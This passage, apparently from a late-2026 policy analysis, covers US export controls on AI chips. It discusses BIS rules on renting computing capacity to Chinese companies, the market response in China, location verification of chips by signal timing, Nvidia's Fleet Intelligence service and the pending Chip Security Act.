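Read this way, the older control can catch deals that fall below the new threshold. A data centre with 1,000 H100s that rents 600 of them to a Chinese company supplies about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the new limit of 12 million, but the customer has 60% of the capacity, which is over the old limit. If a data centre with 10,000 H100s rents 4,000 to a Chinese company, the deal is above the new limit but below the old one, because the customer has only 40% of the capacity.

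Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". The regulation did not mention renting, and BIS had twice advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules. In May 2025, BIS described training for Chinese firms as a red flag for other forbidden uses, which would be strange if it thought large rentals were already unlawful. Its support for a new law also suggests that it did not think so.

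The wording does give BIS some support, because "for an entity" is broader than "to an entity". A cloud company that buys servers only after a Chinese firm has reserved all of them for years looks a lot like a purchasing agent. BIS therefore has a stronger case against such a deal than against a cloud company with hundreds of customers, one of which happened to grow past half.

In the meantime, operators have to decide whether to report themselves. Doing so means admitting to an offence that their lawyers may think never existed, but operators that stay silent lose credit for coming forward if BIS turns out to be right. An operator that applies for a licence by February may effectively have to report itself, because the application has to describe its Chinese customers.

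### Will Chinese customers go elsewhere?

The competitiveness objection is that the rule will push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and reduce American sales without slowing Chinese progress. Some of that shift has started. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report, says all three companies are redirecting part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about US$4 billion) and is considering moving as much as half of it.

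That half is about US$2 billion, or about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October 2026. Other buyers will take the chips while the shortage lasts. Moving to a non-American cloud company would not help Tencent much, because § 744.24 also applies to Nvidia chips in French or Japanese data centres. The legal gap is in the United States, where American operators could take some of the business.

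Chinese companies could use Chinese chips instead, but there are too few. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's most powerful chip performs about half as well as an H100, and that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Feith cited an estimate that Huawei's 2026 output will equal 62,000 to 160,000 B300s, which converts by TPP to about 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent would take two to six years of that output, leaving none for Huawei's present customers. TSMC has also suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers since the rule came out.

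The companies' reactions suggest that the rule hurts them. Alibaba said it might lower its long-term target for data centre capacity, and Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Reuters reported that Z.ai, a Chinese AI start-up, had fallen behind on its next flagship model and that Moonshot feared its major releases would take more than a year instead of six months. Those reports came within weeks of the rule, so some of Z.ai's delay must have other causes, and both firms have a reason to blame Washington.

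Many Chinese companies expected the rule and tried to reserve overseas capacity in early November. This probably gained them little, because BIS gave existing arrangements 90 days rather than a permanent exemption.

The objection is stronger over a longer period, because money that would have gone to Nvidia will now pay for engineering at Huawei, Cambricon and the chip units of Alibaba and ByteDance. But for the next few years, Chinese chipmakers will be limited more by shortages of advanced memory and factory capacity than by a lack of customers. Epoch AI expects memory to hold Huawei back and Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

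## Could chips that report their location do the work of a licence?

BIS requires licences for sales to Malaysia largely because it cannot track the chips once they arrive. If officials could regularly verify that every chip in Johor was still there, they would have less reason to delay the next order. Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a bill now close to passing Congress, argue that location tracking would let American companies sell to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would move on to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

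BIS wrote a version of this bargain into the AI Diffusion Rule, which required middle-tier companies seeking validated end-user status to be able to verify that their chips had not left the approved country. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* notes that BIS named signal timing as one possible method. BIS never enforced the rule, so we don't know how well the bargain would have worked.

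### Timing a reply

Nvidia's recent chips each contain a unique secret key. To check a chip, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature. This process is called attestation. A replica cannot produce the signature, and an old reply cannot be reused because the number changes every time.

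The server also times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Johor after 2 milliseconds. The signal travelled at most about 400 km there and back, so the chip is within about 200 km of the landmark. A reply from Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan about 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds. Even if the signal from Johor had travelled at the full speed of light, the chip would be within 300 km.

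The reply time sets only a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark. The chip's owner can easily delay a reply, and congestion and the time the chip takes to sign also add delay, but the owner can't make the signal travel faster than light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to narrow the chip's possible location by combining timings from several landmarks.

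The operator of the landmarks could underestimate a chip's distance by trying to locate it too precisely. Internet traffic rarely takes the straightest route, so the operator might assume an effective speed of 100,000 km a second and read a 20-millisecond reply as coming from 1,000 km away. A smuggler with a direct fibre line could get the same delay from 2,000 km. Using the full speed of light in fibre is safer, but it produces a larger circle and so requires more landmarks close to the chips.

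Satellite positioning is more precise than signal timing, but it doesn't work well inside data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, found that satellite signals are also easier to fake. It concluded that signal timing is precise enough for export controls.

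### What a reply can and cannot show

| What the landmarks record | What it shows about a chip declared for Johor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A quick reply to Singapore | The chip is near Johor | Who is using it |
| A quick reply to Hong Kong | The chip has left Malaysia | Who moved it, and whether they had permission |
| Only slow replies | Nothing definite | Whether the chip is far away or the connection is slow |
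| No reply | Nothing definite | Whether somebody has smuggled, stored, unplugged or broken it |

The result in the second row would be the clearest evidence of diversion, but a competent smuggler would avoid it by keeping the chip offline or delaying its replies. In practice the system would mostly let honest owners clear themselves, and BIS would have to treat long gaps in a chip's replies as suspicious.

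Some chips will stop reporting their location simply because they fail. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a Johor data centre with 800 H100s would lose three or four a year. If 300 stopped reporting in the same week, somebody should inspect the site.

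Chips also can't respond to location checks while they are in transit or in a warehouse. This gap is serious because smugglers can move servers within weeks, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case. If the buyer had been required to connect its servers within, say, 60 days, the missing ones would have been noticeable by the summer of 2025. The replicas that allegedly fooled the auditors could not have produced valid signatures. The servers would still have been in China, but officials would have had a reason to block the buyer's next order.

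A chip's location does not show who is using it remotely. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Johor responds to a location check as quickly as one that a Malaysian bank uses, so BIS would need to know the customers to tell the two apart.

### What exists in December 2026

CNAS recommended in 2025 that chip designers add software that owners could use to prove their chips were not in China. Nvidia has since released something close to this, a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May 2026. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is as many as the Emirati deal set aside for G42 in a single year.

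A small program that operators install on their servers sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, published in December 2025, reported that the software would estimate location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* says that Nvidia has not explained how it will verify location during audits.

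On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location verification service. The announcement included no start date, list of covered chips or penalty for refusing, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

The service is also more limited on older chips. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, it monitors the H100 and H200, the models Hsu's company smuggled, but supports attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin ranges. This gap may be fixable, since Avellar and Grunewald report that somebody has built a rough timing check for the H100.

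Published figures for location accuracy vary with the distance to the nearest landmark. Voltgrid News reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) put the best accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km). *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports narrowing the position of a Blackwell B200 to 79 km where landmarks were dense, and of an older V100 to 298 km where they were sparse. The paper's method identifies a chip by its physical quirks instead of a secret key, so it also works on rented chips that do not offer attestation.

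Any of these figures is good enough to tell Johor from Shanghai, but not Johor Bahru from Singapore, just across a narrow strait. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so an accuracy of 79 km could be enough to show that a chip there is outside China, but 298 km could not. Vietnam would therefore need its own landmarks.

CSET compared timing with four other approaches: physical inspections, video inspections, inventory software and asking owners to post chips back. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that the team found only timing and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing. Feldgoise said timing has serious limitations, and he still sees inspections as a useful follow-up.

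Avellar and Grunewald take a more favourable view of checking chips by post. They propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. This would test offline chips, which timing checks cannot do. CSET found that postal checks fall short on security, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that a smuggler might send a replica or swap serial numbers. But embassy staff could test a returned chip's key, which would defeat both tricks unless the smuggler kept a genuine chip for every serial number.

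### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the act's inclusion in the annual defence bill. This was the last approval congressional leaders needed. The act is not yet law, but it probably will be, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

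The March version of the bill gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers abroad. If the president signed it this month, the deadline would be December 2027. Companies would also have to tell the government if they had credible evidence of diversion.

The act would not necessarily require signal timing. A July 2025 draft in the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed it beside on-site audits, certification by American-owned companies and other methods that the Secretary might accept. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post that quotes the March text, Rehman (2026) objects that the act calls only for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. If Commerce accepted such audits alone, the act would add little to the inspections that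 allegedly failed with Super Micro.

The same package includes two other chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad, which location checks cannot detect. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment.

### Objections from sellers and buyers

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment on his account, but eight months after the association's warning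 it was requiring customers to use a location-reporting tool.

The security objection is stronger, because attackers can target any program that reports to the outside. In October 2026 the security firm Lava disclosed a flaw in another Nvidia monitoring tool that let outsiders crash it, and Nvidia fixed the flaw. Lava also found more than 12,000 chips worldwide whose operators had left monitoring data open to the internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. To address such worries, Nvidia publishes the code of the Fleet Intelligence program, which can read data but not change an operator's settings. A tool that only answered timing requests would give attackers less to exploit.

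A smuggler who extracted a chip's key could also use a small device in Johor to answer location checks for a chip in Shanghai. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes stronger physical protection for the key. One design in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) seals the chip in an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The paper estimates that the enclosure would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. It would therefore be ready in late 2028 at the earliest. Banks would also be reluctant to lend against servers whose chips might be destroyed this way.

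A location check reveals very little private information, since the owner has already declared that the chips are in Johor. With the flexible hardware, a chip could work out its own position and confirm only that it was in a permitted area. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, says companies would keep the data and notify the government only of credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

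Fleet Intelligence collects much more than location, including power use, temperature and network activity. Nvidia could use those readings to estimate how busy a neocloud's servers were, and it also supplies the neocloud's competitors. A buyer could reasonably accept the timing check but object to the other data collection.

Many governments worry more about control than privacy. A country that builds its hospitals' and ministries' AI systems on American chips may fear that Washington could switch them off. The CAIS Action Fund quotes bill text that rules out kill switches and geofencing (software that stops a chip working outside a set area). That is a meaningful safeguard, but a later Congress could remove it without foreign buyers having a vote.

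Past secret tracking makes it harder to win buyers' trust in chips that report their location. In 2025 Reuters reported, in an article carried by I-Connect007, that American authorities had hidden trackers in some server shipments, usually in the packaging but in one 2024 case inside the servers. Nvidia said in the article that it does not install secret trackers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology. An announced system with published code should worry buyers less than a hidden tracker, but they would still know that Washington wants to follow the hardware.

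China has complained loudest about location tracking. In late July 2025 Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives over American tracking plans and alleged security risks in the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). China's cybersecurity regulator asked whether such features could give Americans a way into secure systems, which Nvidia denies. Beijing has an obvious interest in discouraging a tool against smuggling, so its complaint is weak evidence of a backdoor. The complaint could still reduce Nvidia's sales, because the March text covers exports to any foreign country, which on a plain reading includes the H200s that Washington allows China to buy.

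Cost is the weakest objection, at least for Nvidia. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Nvidia takes in $115.8 billion a quarter, or $12.5 million about every 15 minutes. The cost would be a heavier burden for a start-up with one chip, unless designers shared the landmarks.

### Would it help the buying countries?

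The March text of the act applies whether or not a sale needs a licence, so it would only add a duty for a German data centre that can already buy freely. It would help the Malaysian owner in Johor only if BIS offered something in return.

BIS could, for instance, review the first order individually and let later ones go ahead as long as the earlier chips kept responding to location checks. A front company could then divert one batch before its shipments stopped. An honest operator would face one long wait instead of a long wait for each order. But it would have to install and connect each batch before ordering the next. If its power supply was late, it would need extra time, which smugglers would get too.

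Under this arrangement, officials could refuse only the first order in advance, so they would lose some of the control a licence gives them. It suits buyers that BIS has already examined. For the approved companies in the Emirates, regular location checks would restore some of the oversight that BIS gave up in July 2026, without delaying shipments.

Someone would also have to know how many chips should be reporting their location. Nvidia undercounted Megaspeed's chips, and a landmark cannot detect that a chip is missing if the chip isn't on its list. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want a central register of serial numbers and owners. BIS would first have to ask for the serial numbers, which its monthly reports leave out.

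Location checks would help least where operators have large Chinese customers, because those operators need a separate licence for remote access even if they can prove where their chips are. BIS has not so far offered other operators any licensing relief for using the checks either. Nvidia requires only non-US neoclouds to install the location software, so a Malaysian neocloud will have to install it and still wait for a licence, while an American competitor in the same town has to do neither.
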